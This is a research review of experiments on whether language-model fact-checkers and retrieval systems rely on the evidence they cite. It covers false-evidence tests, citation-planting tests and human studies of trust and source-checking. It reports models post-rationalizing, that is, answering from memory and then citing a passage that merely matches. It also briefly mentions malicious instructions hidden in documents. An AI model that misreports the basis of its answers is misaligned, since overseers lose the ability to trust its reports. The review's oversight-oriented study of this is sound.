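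The next step depends on whether the initial verdict was right. If it was wrong, the model receives accurate evidence, and the correction rate is the share of these claims that it then gets right. If it was right, the model receives false evidence, and the persistence rate is the share that it still gets right. The two combine into a margin:

margin = correction rate − (1 − persistence rate)

The bracketed term is the share of correct verdicts that the false evidence overturned. A positive margin therefore means that accurate evidence corrects the model more often than false evidence misleads it. Sun and colleagues calculate the margin separately for confident and uncertain verdicts and add the two, so the total ranges from −2 to +2.

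The claims come from PolitiFact, Snopes and QuanTemp, a collection of numerical claims. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence by either replacing key names and other details in the real evidence or reversing its meaning.

| Model | Confident and right: kept its verdict despite false evidence | Confident and wrong: corrected by accurate evidence | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 72% | 41% | +0.235 |
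| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | −0.115 |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | −0.521 |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 31% | −0.661 |

The correction rates are low. Even DeepSeek-v3, the best model overall, kept 59% of its confident wrong verdicts after reading accurate evidence. An overseer who finds accurate pages in such a model's packet cannot assume that they corrected the verdict it would have given without them.

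The margins are harder to interpret. A margin of zero could come from a model that always followed its evidence, with a correction rate of 100% and a persistence rate of zero, or from one that never followed it. Five of the seven models had negative margins, which means that false evidence changed their verdicts more often than accurate evidence did. One possible reason is that the claims a model gets wrong from memory are harder in general. Another is that GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to contradict a known answer, while real evidence is often indirect. Either could produce a negative margin in a model that isn't especially susceptible to false evidence.

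The overall margin also gives confident and uncertain verdicts equal weight, regardless of how common each kind is. Only about 7% of DeepSeek-v3's initial verdicts were uncertain, but they account for almost half of its margin.

A second part of the test used claims from 2024 and 2025 news, published after the models' training had ended. Sun and colleagues kept only the claims that the models got wrong from memory. Llama3-8B corrected 95% of its confident errors on these claims, compared with 31% on the older ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that it may accept new information more readily than it revises an old belief. But since every claim in this part was true, a model could also do well by answering *true* whenever it received a document on the subject.

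### Newer and larger models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by 2026 standards. Those in the deletion test date from 2024 and 2025. The Qwen 3.5 judges are newer, but Pavlíček and colleagues ran them in a compressed form with reasoning switched off.

The trends with model size don't clearly predict how frontier models will behave either. In PAVE, margins within the Llama 3 family rose from below zero for the two smallest models tested to 0.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. In *Cited but Unused*, the share of answers from memory also rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest. A larger model stores more facts, which helps it resist a false document but also makes it easier to answer from memory without a true one.

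Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five frontier models on questions and writing tasks rather than fact-checking verdicts. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and a Gemini model. The questions came from psychology, economics and health, and all five models could answer them reliably without help. Luo and colleagues then added a document that argued for a wrong answer, written by a language model in the style of an encyclopedia article.

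The models followed the document in most cases, even though they had shown they knew the right answer. They did the same on one of two older sets of conflicting documents but mostly resisted the other, FaithEval, whose claims are more obviously false. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's internal knowledge, and those responses were much more likely to give the right answer. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer for the user, so an overseer who saw only the answer would often miss the warning.

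In the writing tasks, the models had to use the false document for something practical, such as an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others. GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the false claim more often than any other model.

Older results suggest that whether a model accepts false text depends heavily on how convincing the text is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models in a 2021 experiment kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when researchers only swapped one name for another in a passage. In a 2024 experiment with fluently written false passages, models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper also reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% on questions that tested its own knowledge to 33.7% when it received highly plausible false evidence.

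These results make it unlikely that frontier models simply ignore the documents they are given. They don't show what a model would do if someone deleted the pages supporting its verdict. A model might follow almost any document that contradicts its memory and still answer from memory when it has no document.

### Two ideals for a fact-checker

Deng and colleagues want a verdict to depend on the evidence in the packet, so they tell the model to verify the claim strictly against it. Under that instruction, *supported* is the correct answer to a false claim if the packet says the claim is true. PAVE counts the same answer as a failure, because the model switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one. Sun and colleagues also propose a method that compares how stable a model's verdicts are with and without the evidence. When memory appears much more reliable, the method uses the verdict from memory.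 With Llama3-8B, it averaged 62% accuracy across accurate and false evidence, four points more than the best alternative. In the deletion test, a verdict from memory would count against the model.

The two ideals conflict over how a fact-checker should use its memory, but a fact-checker could satisfy part of each. It could use its memory to challenge a suspicious document, but never as the basis for a verdict. It would abstain when the evidence was missing, and when the evidence looked false it would report the conflict and leave the decision to the overseer. It would not get full marks on either test, because Deng and colleagues' instruction doesn't allow it to challenge the packet, and PAVE rewards only the true verdict.

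Neither ideal fits a system that predicts slow judgments, because such a system should predict a mistaken belief if the person would end up with one. Suppose a local news site wrongly reported that the defense bill contained the full $3 billion for the engine. The system would have to estimate whether a Rhode Island voter would believe the report or go on to read the bill. Deleting or altering the report would not show whether that estimate was correct.

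## Experiments on the citation itself: does it point to the source that was used?

A verdict can depend on its evidence and still cite the wrong page. To test a citation, researchers can leave the evidence in place, change something elsewhere that should not matter, and see whether the citation changes.

### The planting test

The December 2024 paper in which Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation also contains an experiment on post-rationalization. They reasoned that irrelevant text should not change which document a model cites, as long as the answer stays the same. But if a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage with matching words, a few copied words should be enough to attract the citation. The experiment has three steps:

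1. The model answers a question from a handful of retrieved passages and cites some of them.
2. A program copies a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for those words.
3. The model answers again from the altered passages, and the program checks whether it now cites the one with the copied words.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model normally received five passages for each. The copied phrases averaged two to four tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and "Emperor penguin" is typical.

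Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when it was a random one. The rate was 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the passage for something else. These rates cover only the cases in which the copied phrase reappeared in the second answer, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

The highest rate comes from a single model reading passages that researchers had tampered with. It measures how often a copied phrase led the model to cite a passage, and is weak evidence of how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the rate as a finding about citations in general, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as a rate for current systems.

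### A repeat with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (September 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and the program copied four consecutive words from a sentence into another passage. To allow for changes in wording, the program looked for the most similar sentence in the second answer and checked its citation.

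One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the Wikipedia article about him, which mentions the role. Another retrieved passage, a summary of a Batman cartoon episode, mentioned the Joker but neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of this summary and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

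A model might sometimes cite the other passage even without the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which this happens:

attributable rate = *P*(cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(cites the passage | words not planted)

The table shows the results for the Qwen model.

| Dataset | Source of passages | Cited a relevant passage after planting | Same passage without planting | Attributable rate | Attributable rate for random passages |
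|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The zeros in the fourth column follow from the design. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model always chose its most likely next token, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite the passage for the sentence in question. Random passages needed a real control because the program had to swap in a passage from another question. This control made little difference, because the models in the study cited the new passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases in total when it contained no copied words.

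Khan and Bhuyan summarize their results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate is about one in eleven on QAMPARI and one in 35 on RAGTruth. They can't say whether RAGTruth's rate is lower because of its web pages or its longer answers, and they warn against treating the rate on any one dataset as a property of the model.

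### A rate of 90% that meant nothing

In the third version of the experiment, the program plants the words in a passage that the model already cites for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan first counted how often the model cited that passage anywhere in its second answer. The rates were between 79% and 90%, which looks like widespread post-rationalization.

To see what is wrong with this count, suppose an answer about the jet engine cites page A for the sum in the defense bill and page B for President Obama's opposition. If a researcher copies words about the sum into page B and asks the question again, the model will probably still cite page B somewhere, because the answer still needs a source for Obama's opposition.

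Without planted words, the model cited the chosen passages in 100% of cases, because the program had selected only passages that the model already cited. Subtracting this control gives negative rates:

| Dataset | Cited anywhere, with planting | Cited anywhere, without planting | Attributable rate | Attributable rate for the matching sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84% | 100% | −15.9 points | 13.0 points |
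| QAMPARI | 79% | 100% | −21.1 points | 13.0 points |
| HAGRID | 82% | 100% | −18.0 points | 19.7 points |
| RAGTruth | 90% | 100% | −10.4 points | 10.6 points |

The last column counts a citation only if it is attached to the sentence the program took the words from. By this measure, the planted words did attract citations, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found in their version of this test is probably not due to the same artefact, because they say they checked the citation for the copied statement itself. But they didn't report a control, so it is hard to be sure.

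### Why the rate fell from 57% to 14%

Both studies used Natural Questions and planted words in relevant passages that the model had not cited, but Wallat and colleagues found a rate of 57% and Khan and Bhuyan found 14%. Part of the difference arises because Wallat and colleagues left out answers in which the planted words did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer. Khan and Bhuyan object to this filter because their model repeated the words in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing had been planted.

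The filter can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 52 moved citations on Natural Questions came from answers that repeated the words, and only 60% of answers did so, the filtered rate would be about 23%. If the unfiltered count included all of Command R+'s answers, its rate would still be at least 36% (57% of 63%).

The models and the way they cite also differ. The Command R+ system first predicts which documents are relevant, then which of them to cite, and then writes the answer once without citations and once with them. It can also cite several documents for one phrase, so a planted passage can gain a citation without displacing the original one. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the original to be cited. The limit probably lowered their rate, though neither study tested this.

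The length of the planted text could matter in either direction. A name like "Emperor penguin" blends easily into a passage about birds, whereas "Heath Ledger plays the" is an obvious fragment. But four words give a model more text to match than two. Researchers would have to change these differences one at a time to find out how much each contributes.

### Search agents rewarded for correct answers

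Developers increasingly train search agents with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The agent attempts many questions, a program compares its answers with reference answers, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also improves citations, using three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The rewards depended on the final answer and, for R-Search, on steps in the search, but not on the citations.

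The table shows attributable rates for relevant, uncited passages.

| Dataset | Qwen before this training | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents improved by more than chance could explain. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's worse rate on RAGTruth, which was no longer significant when the researchers counted citations anywhere in the answer.

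The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, which is half the original rate on Natural Questions. It could therefore have missed an agent cutting its rate there by a third. On RAGTruth, the original rate was only 2.9%, so a fall of seven points was impossible. The estimates there are more precise, however, and make it unlikely that Search-R1 or ReSearch improved by even one point.

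Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This makes the comparison fair, but the agents weren't trained to work this way. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The study can't show how the agents cite when they choose their own sources. It also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any further training on search tasks.

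As a remedy, Khan and Bhuyan suggest planting words during training and penalising the agent whenever its citation follows them. This would probably teach the agent to ignore stray phrases, but not necessarily to cite the source of its answer. An agent that answers from memory and then carefully picks a passage with the right meaning would never be penalised.

### What a moved citation shows

The planting test changes the input only after the model has given its first answer. If the citation then moves, we learn something about how the model chooses citations, but the first answer may still have come from the passage it cited. In the Heath Ledger case, the model could have taken his name from the article and then chosen the citation by comparing words. The original citation would then be faithful, because the article both supported the answer and helped to cause it.

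Where the answer comes from and how the model picks a citation are separate matters, and the test responds mainly to the second:

| Source of the answer | How the model picks the citation | Is the original citation faithful? | Does planting move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited passage | By meaning | Yes | Rarely |
| The cited passage | By matching words | Yes | Often |
| Memory | By meaning | No | Rarely |
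| Memory | By matching words | No | Often |

So the test can flag a faithful citation and miss an unfaithful one. An attributable rate of 14% therefore doesn't estimate the share of answers that came from memory, which could be higher or lower.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation. They had told the model to answer using only the passages, and planting had put words from the answer into the altered passage, so a model that cites it may simply be following instructions. They did not read the flagged cases to see how often this explanation fits. It fits the Ledger case poorly, because the planted fragment breaks off before naming a role.

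Formatting, like wording, affects citations. *CITECHOICE* (2026) reports an experiment with 113 documents in which turning prose into a bulleted list, without changing a word, raised citations by an estimated 6.7 percentage points.

The fact-changing test by Abbas and colleagues comes closer to measuring where answers originate. In that test, the same Qwen model answered from memory in 8.2% of the cases that could be decided, and it attached a citation to all 35 of these answers. The model therefore does post-rationalize in the strict sense, although the questions differ from Khan and Bhuyan's and the two rates measure different things.

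Abbas and colleagues also had a separate language model check whether the passages supported each answer. It did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, so the answer passes the check. That explanation works for ordinary passages but not for this experiment, because they had removed the original value from every passage. In all 35 cases, the cited passage lacked the value in the answer. The checking model failed to notice these mismatches, though a careful reader could have caught each one.

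### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to see what triggers a citation. (Maria Heuss also worked on the original planting test.) They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, each with a one-sentence document. In one version the document contained the answer. In the other it was a random fact of the same form. They had told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

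They then used activation patching, which means running the model on one version while overwriting part of its internal activity with a copy from the other. After each patch they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after a patch to the irrelevant run, the patch restores half the difference and scores 0.5.

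The signal to cite began in the model's early layers, which marked the second occurrence of a name, such as "Uganda", that appeared in both the document and the question. The question was worded the same in both versions, yet copying the activity at that one word from one version to the other could switch the citation on or off. Many components in the middle layers then passed the signal on. Disrupting one of them could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could bring most of it back.

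The model's representation of its own answer, "Kampala", was not among the places that most affected the citation decision, although Van Dort and Heuss had expected it to be central. They conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering instead of following from it. This would explain why planted words can change a citation without changing the answer.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because they did not trace how the model produced the answer. The processes that produce the answer and the citation could share many components. Their summary of the mechanism also describes a correct answer token as necessary for a citation, which doesn't fit well with full independence. The result is also limited because the irrelevant documents were random facts. The model could tell them from the relevant ones just by matching names, so it had little need for a deeper check. A harder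 test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital.

They could at least change how often the model cited. Making the components they had identified 20% stronger restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On questions that required several documents, the strengthened model cited exactly the right set 2.4% of the time, up from 0.1%. But these changes don't make a citation depend on the source the model used for its answer.

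### Scoring passages by removing them

A more direct way to find out whether a passage influenced a statement is to remove it and see how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement. For a passage *s*, the score is:

drop(*s*) = log *P*(statement | all passages) − log *P*(statement | all passages except *s*)

Here is an example with invented probabilities. A model writes that the defense bill contained $485 million for the jet engine. A news report and the text of the bill, both in the model's packet, give that sum.

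| Packet | Probability of the statement | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | – |
| Without the news report | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Without the bill | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Without either | 0.20 | 1.50 |

This is the redundancy problem again: removed one at a time, neither document seems to matter, but together they matter a great deal.

*ContextCite* reduces this problem by removing random groups of sources. After each removal, it records the log-odds of the statement, log[*P* / (1 − *P*)], and then fits a linear formula that adds up a contribution from each source that is present. In the example, the log-odds are 2.20, 1.99, 1.90 and −1.39. The best linear fit gives the news report a score of 1.75 and the bill a score of 1.84, so both now receive credit. (The full method also pushes small scores towards zero, because usually only a few sources matter.)

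Random removal also takes fewer model runs for long inputs. Scoring 98 sentences one at a time takes 98 extra runs, but *ContextCite* gives an example in which 32 were enough. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for one-at-a-time removal by using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources first, at some loss of accuracy. All these methods need the probability of a particular statement, which providers of closed frontier models generally do not reveal.

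Removing passages shows whether the model needed them, which is not quite the same as whether it used them. However the passages are grouped, this remains a problem when the model also remembers the answer from training. Suppose the model in the example had learned the sum in training, and the probability without either document was 0.85. Both documents would then score close to zero, even if the model had read the sum in the bill.

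This may be why *ContextCite* does very well on one task and badly on another. When its developers hid malicious instructions in a document, the method ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Nothing else would have made the model behave as instructed, so removing the instructions had a large effect. But when Abbas and colleagues used *ContextCite* to distinguish answers based on memory from answers based on passages, it scored 0.507, where 0.5 is chance.

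Abbas and colleagues got better results by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages only at the token that carried the disputed value, such as a year. This method scored about 0.79 on average across six models. But it mostly detects whether a model has already learned the fact, and a model that has learned a fact may still take it from the passage. When they used the scores to flag suspect citations, more than half of the flags were wrong for every model.

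One-at-a-time removal can also overstate influence. *ProvenAI* (2026) asked a model whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two passages that human annotators had marked. When the researchers removed each of the ten retrieved passages in turn, one of the cited passages had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the set of citations. But a change in the citations alone counted as influence, and even a different layout can change the citations, so the seven passages may have contributed nothing to the answer.

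### Reading influence from inside the model

With access to a model's weights, researchers can estimate influence without removing passages one by one. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a two-step method. It first compares the model's predictions for each word with and without the documents, and picks out the words where they differ most. For each of these words, it then calculates which parts of the documents pushed the model towards that word and away from the one it would have written without them. This second step uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the output.

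The first step takes two passes through the model, and the second takes one backward pass for each selected word. For a short answer, this usually requires less compute than dozens of removals, but the amount grows with the length of the answer and the size of the model. Qi and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters. An overseer who uses a commercial system can't run the method.

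On short factual answers in five languages, the basic version of MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83% of the time. A version tuned on 142 annotated examples reached 87%, and a checker that judged support from the translated text reached 84%. These figures are weak evidence that MIRAGE finds the sources a model used, because the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it. A method that tracked influence perfectly would disagree with them whenever a model answered from memory or misread a document.

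One of the paper's examples raises the same problem. A model wrote that people can prevent false alarms by entering a code on the keypad, and cited a home security document that says the code stops the siren after an accidental alarm. MIRAGE linked the sentence to no document, and Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the document doesn't support the sentence. But the sentence looks like a garbled version of the document. If it is, a method that tracks influence should have linked the two.

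### Removing articles from a forecaster's input

A system that predicts a slow judgment as a probability is easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can remove a page and measure how the forecast changes without needing the probability of each word. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) did this with a forecasting model that reads news articles, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. The researchers removed one article at a time for 354 questions and compared how far the forecast moved with how much the written reasoning changed.

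The two were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.215). Of 460 removals that moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, 107 (23%) changed the reasoning no more than rerunning the same prompt would. Some of those moves may be random variation in the forecast. In the rest, an article would have influenced the prediction without leaving any trace in the explanation.

If the predictor in the invented jet engine verdict gave a probability instead of a label, a researcher could test the uncited roll-call page in the same way, averaging several runs with it and several without. A clear difference would show that the page had influenced the prediction. If there was no difference, the predictor might not have used the vote, or it might have learned about it in training.

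## Experiments with readers: who opens the sources, and who catches errors?

An overseer can rarely run a predictor again with a page removed. She gets a verdict, a few sentences and some links, and has to decide what to do with them. Experiments on how people handle such answers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- trust, or how reliable people say an answer is
- checking, or whether they open the sources
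- accuracy when the AI is wrong, or how often they still reach the right conclusion

An overseer mainly needs accuracy on the AI's errors, and neither high trust nor frequent checking guarantees it.

### Trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences. Depending on the group, an answer came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its web address only if they hovered over the number. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

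The average trust rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to rule out chance. People trusted answers with citations more, although the citations had played no part in producing the answers. Even the relevant ones were post-rationalized by design, because the program searched Google for matching pages after each answer was finished.

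Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures only weakly support this. In the main regression, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, a net gain of about 0.13 over no citations. They report no overall test of that gain. Given the spread of the ratings, its standard error would be about 0.11, so the gain could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because the regression treats ten ratings by the same person as independent.

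The penalty for random citations is also hard to explain. Participants could recognise an irrelevant citation only by hovering over it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Ratings of those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to lower the average by 0.27, but the answers whose random citations people checked still averaged 7.55. Part of the penalty may come from differences between the people in each group.

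*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) summarises an experiment in which links and citations significantly increased trust in AI answers, even when those links and citations were incorrect or invented.

Participants who checked a citation gave lower trust ratings, but this doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because they chose whether to check. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, as Ding and colleagues expected. The ratings just before and after a check also show no sign that checking changed anyone's mind about the chatbot. Even people who had looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers less.

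The number of citations, unlike checking, was randomly assigned. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one. If checking greatly reduced trust, the five-citation group should have given lower ratings, but its ratings were slightly higher. This is only suggestive, since five citations might raise trust in other ways, and a row of five numbers is easier to touch with the mouse by accident.

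The study did not record whether the answers were right, so we can't know from it whether the extra trust was misplaced or whether anyone who checked found an error.

### Checking

Outside experiments, people rarely open the cited sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary, and people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same figures in a research paper.

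The true click rate may be slightly higher, because Pew Research Center tracked only the first three links in each summary. A low rate also doesn't mean people accepted many errors. Many searches are trivial, and someone who wants to know when a film starts may reasonably stop at the summary.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that chatbot users checked references more often, but still not much. In ChatGPT, they clicked on about 12% of references and moved the mouse over about 22%, and neither rate was higher in any other system. Users were still highly satisfied, even with a system whose references were less accurate.

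Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found very different behaviour. They asked 208 people to evaluate eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, the screen showed a language model's verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Participants could open each of two evidence documents on the same screen with a click. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

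In an experiment also listed in the table, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave people quiz questions with an AI answer and, in half the cases, three links (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*).

| Study | Setting | What counts as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | People's own Google searches | Clicking on a cited link | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Paid participants, own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers |
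| Kim and colleagues | Paid participants, quiz questions | Clicking on at least one of three links | 22–28% of answers |
| Warren and colleagues | Paid participants, fact-checking task | Opening both documents for all eight claims | 64% of participants |

The last row uses the strictest measure, so the contrast is larger than it looks. Payment can't explain the gap between the last two rows, because both studies paid people recruited through the website Prolific.

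Warren and colleagues think participants opened the evidence so often mainly because they could conveniently read it without leaving the page. They also suggest that the explanations pointed people to the evidence, but 83% of the group without explanations opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups with them, so this is a doubtful reason for the high rate. Finally, they suggest that fact-checking felt more important than a quiz. That is possible, but they cite an earlier study in which only about 7% of people clicked on links even for health questions.

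The task also gave people little other information. The group without explanations saw only a verdict and a percentage, and the instructions described the evidence as reasonably reliable. In early trials, some people read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's prediction, and limited people to five minutes per claim.

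Convenience is a plausible but unproven explanation for the gap, because no study in the table gave one group links to documents and another group the same documents as text on the screen.

### Accuracy when the AI is wrong

Kim and colleagues did measure errors. Each of their 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The AI answered half of the questions correctly. Each of its answers came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when the AI's answer was wrong.

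| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 4.9 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5.4 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 5.6 |

Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, while explanations made them accept more of both. When the AI was wrong, sources made people agree with it less but also made them more confident, so a study that measured only confidence would have missed the improvement.

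People who saw no sources or explanations accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the AI's errors often matched what people would have guessed. An overseer could face the same problem with a predicted slow judgment, because she has little reason to be suspicious if the predictor makes the same mistake her own fast judgment would make.

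If the sources affected only the 28% who clicked, and these people would otherwise have agreed with wrong answers as often as everyone else, the overall fall of 10 points would mean a fall of about 36 points among them, from 78% to 42%. That would be a large benefit, but they would still accept many wrong answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes the same pattern in its summary of Kim and colleagues' work, in which people who verified the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the AI, but some overreliance remained. As in Ding and colleagues' study, though, people chose whether to check, and those who did may already have been more careful.

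### Explanations, passages or both

An older experiment compares more ways of presenting the evidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool others. There were five conditions, with 16 people in each:

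- Claim only.
- Retrieved passages: the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, about 1,900 words in total.
- Explanation: a short paragraph by GPT-3.5, based on those passages, saying whether the claim was true.
- Contrastive explanation: one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false.
- Both: the passages together with the single explanation, which now had citations to them.

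GPT-3.5's explanation gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when that explanation was right and when it was wrong.

| Condition | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% | – |
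| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were right about 74% of claims with the explanation and 73% with the passages, but they took well under half the time with the explanation. When the explanation was wrong, though, people did worse than those who had seen only the claim, because they accepted the wrong verdict about two thirds of the time.

The contrastive explanation avoided this but was less helpful when the single explanation was right. People had to decide which of two arguments was better, and GPT-3.5 sometimes invented facts for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. GPT-3.5 repeated this ranking when arguing for the claim but correctly placed him fifth when arguing against it.

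The condition that showed people both the explanation and the passages is closest to a cited verdict from a predictor. These people took as long as those who read the passages alone, but where the AI was wrong, they were right less often (43% against 54%). The passages may still have helped somewhat compared with the explanation alone (43% against 35%), but with only 16 people per condition, that gain could be chance.

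The passages-only group judged the claims without seeing the AI's verdict, so their 54% doesn't measure how well people catch errors in a verdict they have been shown. An overseer could copy their approach by reading the evidence and forming an opinion before looking at the predictor's answer, but she would lose most of the time the predictor was supposed to save.

Overall accuracy can also be a misleading measure of oversight. If people had accepted every explanation, they would have been right 78% of the time, more often than they were when using their own judgment. At the rates in the table, explanations lead to higher overall accuracy than passages whenever the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. A very accurate AI could therefore make explanations look like the best option, even though people would still miss most of its errors.

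Si and colleagues also looked at how people rejected wrong explanations. People who saw only the explanation most often rejected it because it contradicted itself (41%). For example, GPT-3.5 said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then confirmed both facts. People who also had the passages mostly relied on those instead (64%). Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so their readers would depend more on the passages.

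### Explanations that point to the evidence

Warren and colleagues' results are more encouraging. One of their explanations gave reasons for the verdict and the other for the model's certainty or uncertainty. Both referred to particular parts of the two documents. For example, one claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. According to the explanation for the verdict, the original quotation was about badly placed windmills, and a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

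| Group | Used the AI's prediction when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly affected how often people used wrong predictions. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied to the evidence make inconsistencies easier to spot, and some participants said they had found errors this way.

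The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small increase in overreliance. Because every group had access to the evidence, the experiment also can't show that the evidence reduced overreliance, or that the explanations would have been harmless without it.

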